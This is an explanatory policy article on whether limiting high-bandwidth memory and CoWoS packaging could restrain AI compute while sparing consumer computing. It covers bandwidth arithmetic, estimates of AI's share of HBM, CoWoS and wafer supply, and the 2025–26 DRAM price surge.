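# Can limits on high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging restrain AI while sparing general computing?

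## What HBM and CoWoS do, and the case for restricting them

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging are two of the main inputs to AI accelerators, the data-centre processors on which companies train and run large AI models. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor. CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, is the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join the processor and memory in a single package. An Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU needs both, along with a processor cut from the most advanced silicon wafers. A phone or laptop also needs advanced silicon, but usually contains neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging.

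That difference matters to anyone who wants governments to be able to slow the growth of AI computing, whether because they fear the technology or want to hold back a rival state. Limits would cost much less and be easier to defend politically if they mostly spared phones, PCs, ordinary servers and scientific computing. HBM and CoWoS look like the places to apply such limits.

### How an accelerator is made

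An accelerator starts as a logic die, a piece of silicon circuitry that does the arithmetic. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic, printing many dies on a wafer and then cutting them apart. Current accelerators use processes of the 3 to 5 nanometre class. This label names a generation and no longer corresponds to the size of anything on the chip (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Phone and PC processors are made on the same kind of wafer.

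Nearly all computers keep their working data in DRAM, usually on chips that sit on a circuit board some distance from the processor and connect to it through a fairly narrow link. To make HBM, which is also DRAM, the manufacturer grinds the dies thin, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, and runs tiny vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), through the stack to carry power and signals. The base die handles the traffic between the stack and the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American firm, Micron, produce 97% of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

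HBM is fast because it has many wires, each running at an unremarkable speed. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 wires, each carrying 6.4 gigabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Develops HBM3 DRAMs*. Multiplying the two and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 819 gigabytes per second per stack. A 64-wire channel at the same speed per wire would carry 51 gigabytes per second. The next generation, HBM4, doubles the width to 2,048 wires and raises the speed of each to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 2 terabytes per second, the figure Semiconductor Digest reports from the industry standard.

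*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a study from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that neither a printed circuit board nor the ordinary base of a chip package can hold wiring as dense as HBM's thousand wires per stack. The processor and the memory therefore sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring, usually made of silicon. TSMC places the logic dies and the HBM stacks on the interposer, then mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to the rest of the machine. The stacks have to touch the edge of the processor to save time and energy, but other connections take up two of its four edges. Room along the remaining two is limited, so the memory has to be stacked upwards.

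All this makes HBM harder to produce than ordinary memory. The vias take up area. Patel and colleagues find that an SK Hynix DDR4 die, the kind used in servers and PCs, holds 85% more data per square millimetre than the company's HBM3 die. Stacking also multiplies small failure rates. If each bonding step succeeds 99% of the time, eight steps leave about 92% of stacks intact and twelve leave about 89%. Real yields are worse because small defects in the lower layers add up. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading AI chips by the end of 2025.

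HBM and laptop memory compete for much of the same factory capacity, because a memory maker can convert a line from DDR wafers to HBM wafers, mainly by adding tools to form the vias and the tiny solder bumps that connect the layers. HBM4 also overlaps with logic chip manufacturing, because its base die is made with a logic process, whereas earlier generations used a DRAM process, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) notes.

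For a regulator, the most important separation between HBM and the processor is in time and place. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are fabricated about sixteen weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that the CoWoS step happens about eight weeks before. The HBM must be on hand by the CoWoS step. It arrives as a distinct product, from a different company and often a different country, so regulators can count, tax or block it before it is packaged with a processor.

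### Why AI needs the bandwidth

A processor can only do arithmetic on data that has reached it. The fetching and the calculating overlap, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. Engineers put this as a rule:

*attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)*

"Operations per byte" is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. A program that reuses its data heavily can keep the processor busy with modest memory bandwidth, but one that uses each number only once is limited by memory speed, however fast the processor is.

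*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That bandwidth is roughly what four HBM3 stacks would deliver at full rated speed. Dividing operations by bandwidth shows that a program has to perform about 295 operations on every byte it fetches before the H100's arithmetic becomes the limit.

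Language models often fall far short of that. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one) for a single user, a model uses every parameter, performing one multiplication and one addition for each. At 16-bit precision a parameter occupies two bytes, so the model performs one operation per byte. At that ratio, the rule gives the H100 an attainable speed of 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of one percent of its peak.

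Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters, so that its weights fill 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Generating each token requires reading all 60 gigabytes, which takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.06 milliseconds. The chip therefore produces about 56 tokens a second, and making its logic ten times as fast would not increase that rate. With a tenth of the memory bandwidth, it would produce between five and six tokens a second.

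Running a language model has two phases, and only the second, decode, works like the example above. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. Each weight fetched from memory serves every token of the prompt, so a thousand-token prompt gets roughly a thousand operations out of each byte, and arithmetic is the limit. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time and runs in full for each. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this cache to a private notebook, one per conversation, that gains an entry with every token and that the model rereads from the beginning at every step.

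Operators of AI services partly solve this problem by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. On the H100, the weight calculations would reach the balance point at a batch of about 295. Batching doesn't help with the cache in the same way, because each conversation has its own and nobody else's tokens can use it. The calculation on the cache stays at about one operation per byte at any batch size. A common design in which several parts of the model share cache entries raises that to perhaps eight, still far short of 295. Memory capacity also limits the batch size. In the example, the weights leave 20 gigabytes free, so two long conversations with 10-gigabyte caches would fill the chip's memory.

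Memory has become more of a constraint over time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that peak arithmetic speed grew about seven-fold from Nvidia's A100 to its B200, while HBM bandwidth grew about four-fold. Patel and colleagues add that developers respond to each increase in memory by building larger models and allowing longer conversations, until the memory is full again.

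This means that HBM matters more for some AI work than for other work. Training a model on existing text processes many tokens in parallel, as prefill does, and depends more on arithmetic, so a shortage of bandwidth would hurt it less than it would hurt a chatbot service. The gap has narrowed because developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating those attempts is decode, so a limit on HBM would affect training as well as use, though not evenly. If a government worried only about the size of the largest training run, restricting HBM would be a rather indirect way to limit it.

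### The argument for a limit

Broader restrictions on AI hardware act further up the supply chain. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several: withholding silicon wafers or the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, capping chip factories' output and inspecting them, or shutting the factories down and checking by satellite that they stay shut. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, so withholding them would be a powerful restriction. But restricting the machines or the factories would also affect phones, PCs and network equipment, which depend on them as AI does. HBM makers use EUV too.

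Some advocates accept that tradeoff. The blog post *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* proposes eliminating the most advanced chip factories, arguing that smartphones and laptops have barely improved in recent years and that consumers would give up little besides AI. That may be true of quality, but people also buy phones to replace broken ones, and the post doesn't establish whether older factories could make enough chips for everyone.

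Supporters of a narrower approach would argue that frontier AI needs very large numbers of accelerators, and that all the leading accelerators use HBM and need CoWoS or something like it to connect the HBM. AI chip designers bought over 90% of both in 2025, compared with about 12% of leading-edge logic. Few companies make them, and those companies are in countries that already cooperate on export controls. So one or more governments could slow AI by limiting these two inputs, while the factories that serve everyone else carried on.

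Competition for scarce wafers makes this case stronger than the percentages suggest. AI companies can pay more for a wafer than phone makers can, and Epoch AI observes that in 2024 and 2025 AI chip designers could expand their share of leading-edge logic by outbidding other customers. If a general limit applied to those wafers and AI buyers were always served first, the regulator would have to remove about 94% of the world's leading-edge wafers to halve AI's supply, and phone and PC makers would lose theirs first. Real bidding would be less lopsided, but other buyers would still tend to lose more than AI companies. That is a serious objection to any cap on a shared input that does not also specify who may buy. HBM and CoWoS have few other buyers to displace.

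The governance literature supports several of the premises. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is physical, measurable and made by a very concentrated supply chain, and they recommend leaving non-AI computing out of any such regime. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that governments could halt the production of new AI chips if they had to, since only a handful of chip factories, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers exist. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. On its website, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says that stopping the production of specialised AI chips "need not have much effect on consumer hardware", but concedes that AI chips and phone chips share some production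 infrastructure.

The proposal on that website is to monitor the shared factories and make sure they produce only chips not specialised for AI. If inspectors inside TSMC can check which designs it makes, they can count accelerators directly, and phones are safe without any rule about memory. Limiting HBM or CoWoS is therefore worthwhile only where counting accelerators fails or needs a second check. It could fail, for example, when a chip factory is hidden or uncooperative, but that factory may still have to get its memory from somewhere else. China is close to this position, because its own foundry, SMIC, can make AI processors for Huawei, but the best memory to put beside them comes from Korea.

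### What would have to be true

The case for restricting an input depends on three things: share (how much of the input AI uses), substitution (how well AI can do without it), and separation (whether a regulator can distinguish it from similar goods). An input can be a good target by one measure and a poor one by another.

AI's share of purchases is easy to measure but also easy to overrate, because it describes only who buys the input today, at today's prices, and that can change. The first product to use HBM was a graphics card for video games, AMD's Fiji, in 2015. Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing part of leading-edge wafers as its chips move to the 3 nanometre process, which would narrow the difference between wafers and HBM or CoWoS. A cap could also do serious harm to buyers with a small share. For example, a research laboratory that buys a fraction of one percent of the world's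 HBM and has no alternative could be hit as hard as an AI company, and it would have less money to bid for supply.

An accelerator with slower memory still works, so how strongly a limit on HBM restrains AI depends on how many more chips, how much more electricity and how many years of redesign developers would need to get the same output. Substitution could also affect general computing. If AI developers responded to the limit by buying up the conventional memory that goes into phones and graphics cards, the limit would harm the people it was supposed to protect.

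In the extreme case, developers could substitute consumer hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would both register and inspect AI chips. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, and nobody could do that in secret. The plan is meant to leave laptops alone, but if consumer hardware production headed towards twice its current level, its designers would put tradable limits on consumer chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they could not train AI.

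To restrict HBM or CoWoS while sparing general computing, a rule must define the technology clearly and officials must be able to control it. HBM is fairly easy to define by its stacked dies, its vias and its thousand-wire connection. It is harder to control, because the wafers start out in the same plants as ordinary DRAM and a small, valuable component is easy to move. CoWoS is hard even to define, because it is one company's name for one family of processes. Manufacturers could avoid a rule that covered only CoWoS by doing the same job under another name, but a rule that covered every method of putting several dies in one package would include many products that have nothing to do with AI.

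### Denial and a general cap

Restricting these inputs can mean two different policies. A state can deny them to a rival while its own companies keep buying, or a group of states can cap them for everyone, including themselves. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development among countries and changing its overall pace as separate entries among possible policies. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which three include export controls on AI chips and only two include caps on chip production.

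Almost all the practical experience is with denial. The main case is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 export rule on HBM, which was aimed at China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* interprets the rule's goal as degrading the Chinese AI industry. Denial alone does not necessarily reduce the world's supply of accelerators. After the rule closed off most Chinese purchases, the four leading US chip designers increased theirs, and by the second half of 2025 they were consuming nearly all the HBM there was. Such an episode can provide useful evidence about smuggling, stockpiling and domestic replacements, but very little about how a worldwide cut in HBM would affect laptop prices, because no such cut took place.

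In principle, a cap might even help laptop buyers. Memory makers that could no longer sell more HBM could use their spare DRAM wafers for conventional memory. Denial would not free up wafers, because the HBM would go to another AI company.

If Chinese companies have found it hard to do without HBM, that is weak evidence that everyone would under a general cap. When one country is denied HBM, the engineers looking for alternatives are mostly its own, working with whatever manufacturing equipment they can still get. Under a general cap, Nvidia, Google and every other accelerator designer would be looking too, and they could use TSMC's best processes.

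An agreed cap would probably be easier to enforce than export controls. A state trying to deny HBM to a rival has to track small packages through distributors and shell companies in third countries, and the rival's government has good reason to help the smugglers. States that had agreed to a cap could put inspectors in the memory and packaging plants to count the output. But they would first have to persuade SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC, and the governments that depend on them, to give up growth in some of the companies' most profitable products ever.

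## AI's share of memory, packaging and wafers in 2025

The main evidence for targeting HBM and CoWoS comes from Epoch AI. It estimates that the four largest designers of AI accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI worked these shares out from company accounts, prices and trade reports because no company publishes them. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, and Nvidia reports revenue but not how many chips of each kind it sold.

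### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

Each share is the amount the four designers used divided by the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3 nanometre and $17,500 for 5 nanometre, and adding roughly a tenth for other manufacturers. It measures HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's estimate that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it uses trade reports of monthly capacity at the end of each year (35,000 to 40,000 wafers in 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025) and assumes capacity grew linearly between them.

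To find out how much the designers used, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each one made and multiplies by what a chip contains. For memory, Epoch AI uses this formula:

*HBM used = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield*

Dividing by the yield accounts for the memory wasted when packaging fails. Suppose a company made a million accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, paid $12 a gigabyte, and 96% of the packages worked. It would have used $2.4 billion of HBM, or about 7% of the 2025 market.

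Making a chip uses up its inputs weeks before the chip ships, so Epoch AI shifts the dates to match. It also counts chips that designers made but could not sell. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and US export restrictions that April had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip it designed for China. Those chips did no AI work while unsold, but nobody else could use the HBM inside them.

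Nearly every number in the calculation is uncertain. Epoch AI therefore gives each one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, computing the shares 10,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges. It reports the median and the interval that holds 90% of the results. The intervals don't account for an error that affects the whole model. If Epoch AI had overestimated chip sales, for example, all three shares would be too high. The gap between the 90% and 12% shares is therefore more trustworthy than either figure.

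Epoch AI's fuller version of the estimate puts AI's share slightly lower, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of advanced logic. Both versions imply that AI chips used about 400,000 wafers. The logic share is lower in the fuller version mostly because it is calculated from output in calendar 2025, which was larger than the output in the year to August 2025 used in the first version. Nvidia is by far the biggest customer for HBM and CoWoS, the two scarcer inputs.

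| Share of 2025 supply | CoWoS | HBM by value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% |
| Everyone else, unused capacity and error | 13% | 10% |

*Epoch AI's median estimates, rounded. Amazon's CoWoS share is what remains of the four designers' total after subtracting the other three.*

Other estimates are similar. The market research firm TrendForce put the same four companies' share of HBM at 95%. *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which Nenni posted on the industry forum SemiWiki, gives a forecast of 2025 CoWoS demand with Nvidia at 63%, Broadcom (which helps make Google's chips) at 13%, and AMD and Marvell at 8% each. Epoch AI cites SemiWiki's shares as a check on its own, but the two sets of estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch's capacity figures match those in Nenni's post.

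Both shares also changed during the year, which the annual figures don't show. The four designers took 98 to 99% of CoWoS in the winter of 2024 to 2025, then 83 to 86% after TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. A small cut in CoWoS in autumn 2025 might have had little effect on AI, because some of the remaining capacity was probably idle, but the same cut in HBM would have reduced accelerator output almost immediately.

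### Halving the supply

Suppose a regulator halves the supply of an input and every buyer loses half of what it had. For wafers, AI companies would lose 6% of the world's supply and everyone else would lose 44%, or about seven wafers for every one that AI companies lose. For HBM, if AI's share is 90%, AI companies would lose 45% of the world's supply and everyone else would lose at most 5%.

The loss outside AI is at most 5 points, and could be well below that, because the last 10% is what remains after Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' share. Epoch AI does not track accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Huawei or Cambricon, so their HBM falls into the remainder, along with stockpiles, unused supply and errors in the model. In the last quarter of 2024 the remainder was more than a third of the world's HBM. Epoch AI links much of that to Chinese companies buying ahead of the US export rule,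 and those buyers mostly wanted HBM for AI too.

The HBM market roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so halving it in 2025 would have returned it to about its 2024 value.

The bigger problem with this calculation is that it assumes all buyers share the cut equally. If AI companies can outbid other buyers, as the argument for a narrow limit supposes, they will keep as much of their supply as they can, and the other buyers will bear the losses. The table compares the results of an equal cut with those of a rule that applies only to AI.

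| Percentage points of world supply lost | Wafers: AI | Wafers: others | HBM: AI | HBM: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every buyer loses half | 6 | 44 | 45 | up to 5 |
| Supply halves, AI companies buy first | 0 | 50 | 40 | up to 10 |
| A rule halves AI purchases only | 6 | 0 | 45 | 0 |

If AI companies buy first, a general cut in wafers takes nothing from them, while other buyers lose more than half of their supply. An HBM cut still restrains AI companies, because they can't take much from the few other buyers. But those buyers, such as the makers of supercomputers and network equipment, could lose their entire HBM supply.

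### Would AI companies really get the wafers?

AI companies can afford to pay more for wafers. By Epoch AI's estimate, logic made up $7 billion of the $52 billion that the four designers spent on chip components in 2025, so doubling the price of wafers would have raised their component costs by only about 13%. But makers of expensive phones could pay more too. A wafer holds roughly 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres, so the silicon in each is worth about $33. Doubling the wafer price would therefore add about $33 to the cost of an $800 phone, which would be unwelcome but manageable for Apple.

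*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis study (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), describes TSMC as choosing among customers rather than simply selling to the highest bidder, and as giving AI infrastructure clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. AI designs bring TSMC more revenue per chip and most of its growth, and their buyers commit to orders years ahead, while phone and PC sales are barely growing. Chiam and colleagues consider phones the most likely source of spare wafers, especially as expensive memory reduces demand for phones. If TSMC moved a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for phones in 2026 to accelerators, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

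Apple's troubles in 2026 fit this account. Early in the year, the company said that TSMC's leading-edge supply would limit its sales. Tom's Hardware's *Apple concedes it is constrained by TSMC's supply of advanced chips* called this Apple's first such admission in years. By spring, the iPhone 17's processors were in short supply, which MacRumors' *Apple's Q2 2026 Earnings Call* attributed to AI chips using the same 3 nanometre process. In July, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, was still warning of a quarter of what Fortune's *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (2026) called "scrambling on the supply side".

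Demand for the iPhone 17 was exceptionally strong and Apple's revenue was growing at a double-digit rate, so the shortage limited Apple's growth rather than shrinking its business. But Apple is TSMC's most important phone customer, and it had trouble getting wafers even without a government cap. A smaller phone company would probably do worse under a cap.

### The move to 3 nanometres

The 12% figure for wafers was out of date by early 2026. Most of the accelerators sold in 2025 used 4 or 5 nanometre processes. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) explains that Nvidia, Google and Amazon then moved their new designs to 3 nanometres, which many phone and PC processors were still using. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nanometre wafers in 2026, and in their model the share reaches 86% in 2027.

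These percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because they leave out the 5 nanometre class and include the ordinary processors and network chips that go into AI data centres. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts 3 nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, or about 2 million a year. If 5 nanometre output stays at its 2025 level of about 2.4 million wafers a year, 60% of 3 nanometre capacity is roughly equivalent to a little over a quarter of the two classes combined. This estimate excludes the many Nvidia chips that still use the 5 nanometre process.

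The forecast that AI will take 86% of 3 nanometre wafers in 2027 should be treated with some caution, because it is hard to reconcile with another SemiAnalysis article. *Apple TSMC The Partnership That Built* forecasts that Nvidia will overtake Apple as a buyer of these wafers only by the end of that year, but an 86% share for AI would leave Apple sharing the other 14% with all the remaining buyers.

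AI's share of an input is an imperfect guide to whether to restrict it, because a high share can mean either that the input was never much use to anyone else or that other users have already lost it. If the forecast is right, AI's share of 3 nanometre supply will be high in 2027 because AI companies will have pushed out the phone and PC makers. Halving the supply that year, with every buyer losing the same proportion, would take 43% of the original supply from AI and 7% from other uses, nearly as good a ratio as HBM had in 2025.

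Some of the displaced buyers can move to 2-nanometre wafers. Phone chip designers are doing so in 2026, mainly to avoid the queue for 3 nanometres, Liu (2026) reports in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*. Apple said the move was easing its own shortage, according to Chen (2026) in *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*. But the 2-nanometre process still brought in only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 33% for 3 nanometres, Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. By September, 2-nanometre wafers were also in short supply, along with 3-nanometre wafers and CoWoS, Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. AMD's next accelerator already uses 2 nanometres for some of its dies, and Chiam and colleagues expect other AI designers to follow. A cap on 3-nanometre wafers alone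 would encourage them to move sooner, and they would then compete with phone makers again, this time for 2-nanometre wafers.

TSMC is adding capacity, but new factories take years to reach production. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nanometre plant in Tainan and plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to Zhang Yaqi's report for Wallstreetcn.

Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that the main constraint had shifted again, from CoWoS to wafers. If accelerator makers are short of wafers and have packaging to spare, a packaging cut would not reduce their output until it had removed the spare capacity. Regulators would have trouble planning around this, because the forecasts are poor. In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES called a shortage of CoWoS and similar packaging unlikely in 2026, but by September 2026 it was reporting one.

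### A wafer limit for AI only

A government that wanted to limit wafers could avoid most of the harm to phones by restricting only the wafers used for AI. TSMC needs a separate set of printing masks for each chip design, so it knows which wafers will become accelerators and which will become phone processors. It could fill orders for phones and PCs as usual and stop making accelerators when they reached a quota. On the 2025 figures, halving AI's use would free 6% of the world's wafers for other customers.

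A limit on wafers for AI would be difficult to apply to chips with more than one use. Nvidia's Vera processor is a general-purpose CPU that sits beside the company's accelerators, and the same racks contain 3-nanometre network switches. Chiam and colleagues count both as AI. If the limit left them out, AI companies could go on buying wafers for them; if it covered every server CPU and switch, it would affect ordinary data centres. Graphics cards are harder still, because the same chip can run a game or a small language model. A limit on HBM avoids most of these problems, since gaming graphics cards and ordinary server CPUs do not contain any, although some older graphics cards did.

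### HBM in consumer products

AMD's Fiji chip introduced HBM in 2015 in gaming cards such as the Radeon R9 Fury X. Fiji had four one-gigabyte stacks and a bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second. Nvidia put the next generation of HBM into a data-centre chip, the P100, in 2016, but AMD still used it for games in its Vega cards of 2017 and the Radeon VII of 2019. In 2018 Intel sold a laptop processor with AMD graphics and an HBM stack in the same package.

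Cost drove HBM out of gaming cards. A gaming card has to sell for hundreds of dollars, and GDDR, the conventional memory for graphics, needs no stacking and no interposer. AMD returned to GDDR for its mainstream cards in 2019, and a year later it added a large cache to the graphics processor so that games had to fetch less from memory. Consumers therefore have a decent substitute, and a cap on HBM today would take nothing away from people who play games, though it could still prevent future products.

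AI is the most likely reason for fast memory to return to consumer devices. A current phone might have 64 memory wires that each carry 9.6 gigabits per second, or 77 gigabytes per second in total. A language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, fills 3.5 gigabytes, and the phone has to read all of it for every token, so it can produce at most about 22 tokens a second. A single HBM3 stack would raise that limit to more than 230, but few people would want to pay for one or carry the battery needed to run it. HBM also uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, by Chiam and colleagues' estimate, and the ratio is rising towards four. Phone makers are unlikely to get much HBM while AI companies want the entire supply.

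Samsung has presented a cheaper stacked memory for phones, made from low-power DRAM, that it hopes to sell from about 2028, and SK Hynix has developed a similar method. People in the industry often call this "mobile HBM", but the maker stacks ordinary phone memory dies like a staircase and connects their exposed edges with copper posts or wires, instead of drilling vias through the dies as in HBM. A legal definition based on vias and a thousand-wire connection would therefore exempt these phones, unlike one that covered any stack of DRAM. Regulators might be tempted to adopt the broader definition if accelerator designers began to use the phone memory.

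A successful cap could also change who buys HBM. If a rule limited only AI companies' purchases, memory makers would have idle production lines and a reason to look for other customers. They could convert the lines back to conventional memory or sell HBM at lower prices to gaming card makers. The 90% share comes from a year in which AI companies bought nearly all the HBM available, and it might not last long under a cap.

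Consumer products have begun to use packaging closer to that of AI chips. DIGITIMES expected Apple's A20 phone processor to use a TSMC process called WMCM, which joins several chips at the wafer stage, and to add to demand for "chip-on-wafer" capacity, the first half of CoWoS. A cap on the chip-on-wafer step could therefore affect the iPhone, although a cap that named only CoWoS would not.

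## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

AI companies buy about 90% of the world's HBM, but memory makers produce it in the same factories as the ordinary DRAM in phones and laptops, so both draw on the same supply of wafers. Between autumn 2025 and the end of 2026, while AI companies bought more memory of every kind, the contract price of ordinary DRAM rose about six-fold. The shortage is good evidence of how much HBM production hurts other memory buyers, and of how much a limit on it might help them.

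### From shared wafers to separate products

All modern DRAM stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) describes the fabrication methods as broadly similar for every type. Almost all the differences between types are in the circuits that carry data on and off the die. For instance, a phone memory chip has 16 data wires, while an HBM die has 256.

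A memory maker can switch a DDR5 line to HBM by printing a different design and adding the tools that make through-silicon vias. DDR5 dies don't need vias or stacking, so they go into ordinary packages, which are then mounted on a module.

An HBM die is about twice as large as a DDR die of the same capacity. If a maker also lost a third of its HBM dies in production, beyond what it loses with DDR5, it would need three times as many wafers per gigabyte of HBM as per gigabyte of DDR5.

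That is close to Chiam and colleagues' estimate. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) also put the ratio at three to one against DDR5, rising with each generation of HBM. By June 2026, Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, had put it at more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026).

At a ratio of three to one, a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of DDR5. If a factory that makes only DDR5, 100 units of it, moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM, it will make 90 units of DDR5 and 3.3 units of HBM. Its DDR5 customers lose 10% of their supply, and its total output falls by almost 7%. At four to one, the same tenth of the wafers would yield only 2.5 units of HBM. At three to one, an accelerator with 192 gigabytes of HBM takes the wafer capacity of 576 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 36 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

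### The price record

Large buyers negotiate DRAM contracts every quarter or so, and TrendForce surveys the prices. Conventional DRAM prices rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, and almost doubled in the next quarter, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). Prices have kept rising since then, but in smaller increases, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

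| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM contract price | DRAM industry revenue, including HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | $53.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | $97.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | $154.7 billion |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (forecast) | $192.6 billion |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | |

*TrendForce's figures. Price changes are from the quarter before.*

Multiplied together, these changes amount to a 5.5- to 6.6-fold increase. Three of the five are forecasts, but the revenue figures support them. Revenue grew 3.6-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, about what the price changes alone would produce if shipments had barely grown.

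TrendForce does not expect DRAM prices to fall soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports its forecasts of quarterly price growth for 2027, which decline from 5–10% in the first quarter to 0–5% in the last. Together they imply a further rise of 8–31% over the year. Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), though a company negotiating long contracts has an interest in saying so.

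### Phones, PCs and consoles

Patel, Koch and Tanj put the price of ordinary DRAM at around $3 a gigabyte in 2024. A laptop maker still paying that in mid-2025 would have spent about $48 on 16 gigabytes, and a six-fold rise would raise that to about $288. Few makers could absorb that increase on a cheap laptop.

Device buyers paid part of the higher cost of memory. In June 2026 Micron expected the PC and smartphone industries to earn more that year while selling fewer devices, according to moomoo's transcript, *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. The average device price must therefore have been rising, partly because makers were favouring their expensive models. On a separate call with Micron, an analyst who covers Apple took Apple's recent comments to mean that it would pay full price for DRAM and pass the cost on to customers (AllMind, *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings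 Call*). Makers of cheap phones have less room to pass on the cost. Su (2026) reported for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk that in October phone production was still shrinking and laptop makers were about to use up the memory they had bought at lower prices.

Games consoles face a related shortage. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X use GDDR6, a type of graphics memory that suppliers are phasing out. Its successor, GDDR7, is scarce because manufacturers are using their advanced production lines to make server memory, and Su reports that most of the demand for GDDR7 now comes from AI chips. PC brands have started to consider GDDR6 again to save money, which adds to the competition for the remaining supply.

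PC and phone companies had trouble with supply as well as price, because memory makers favored AI servers. DRAMeXchange reports that in the second quarter of 2026 makers gave most of their additional output to high-capacity modules for AI servers, which left less for PC and phone companies. Micron's unit that sells to those companies earned an 88% margin in the quarter that ended in September, but it was the only Micron unit to ship less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Su expects PC memory supply to shrink in 2027 as makers move more capacity to servers.

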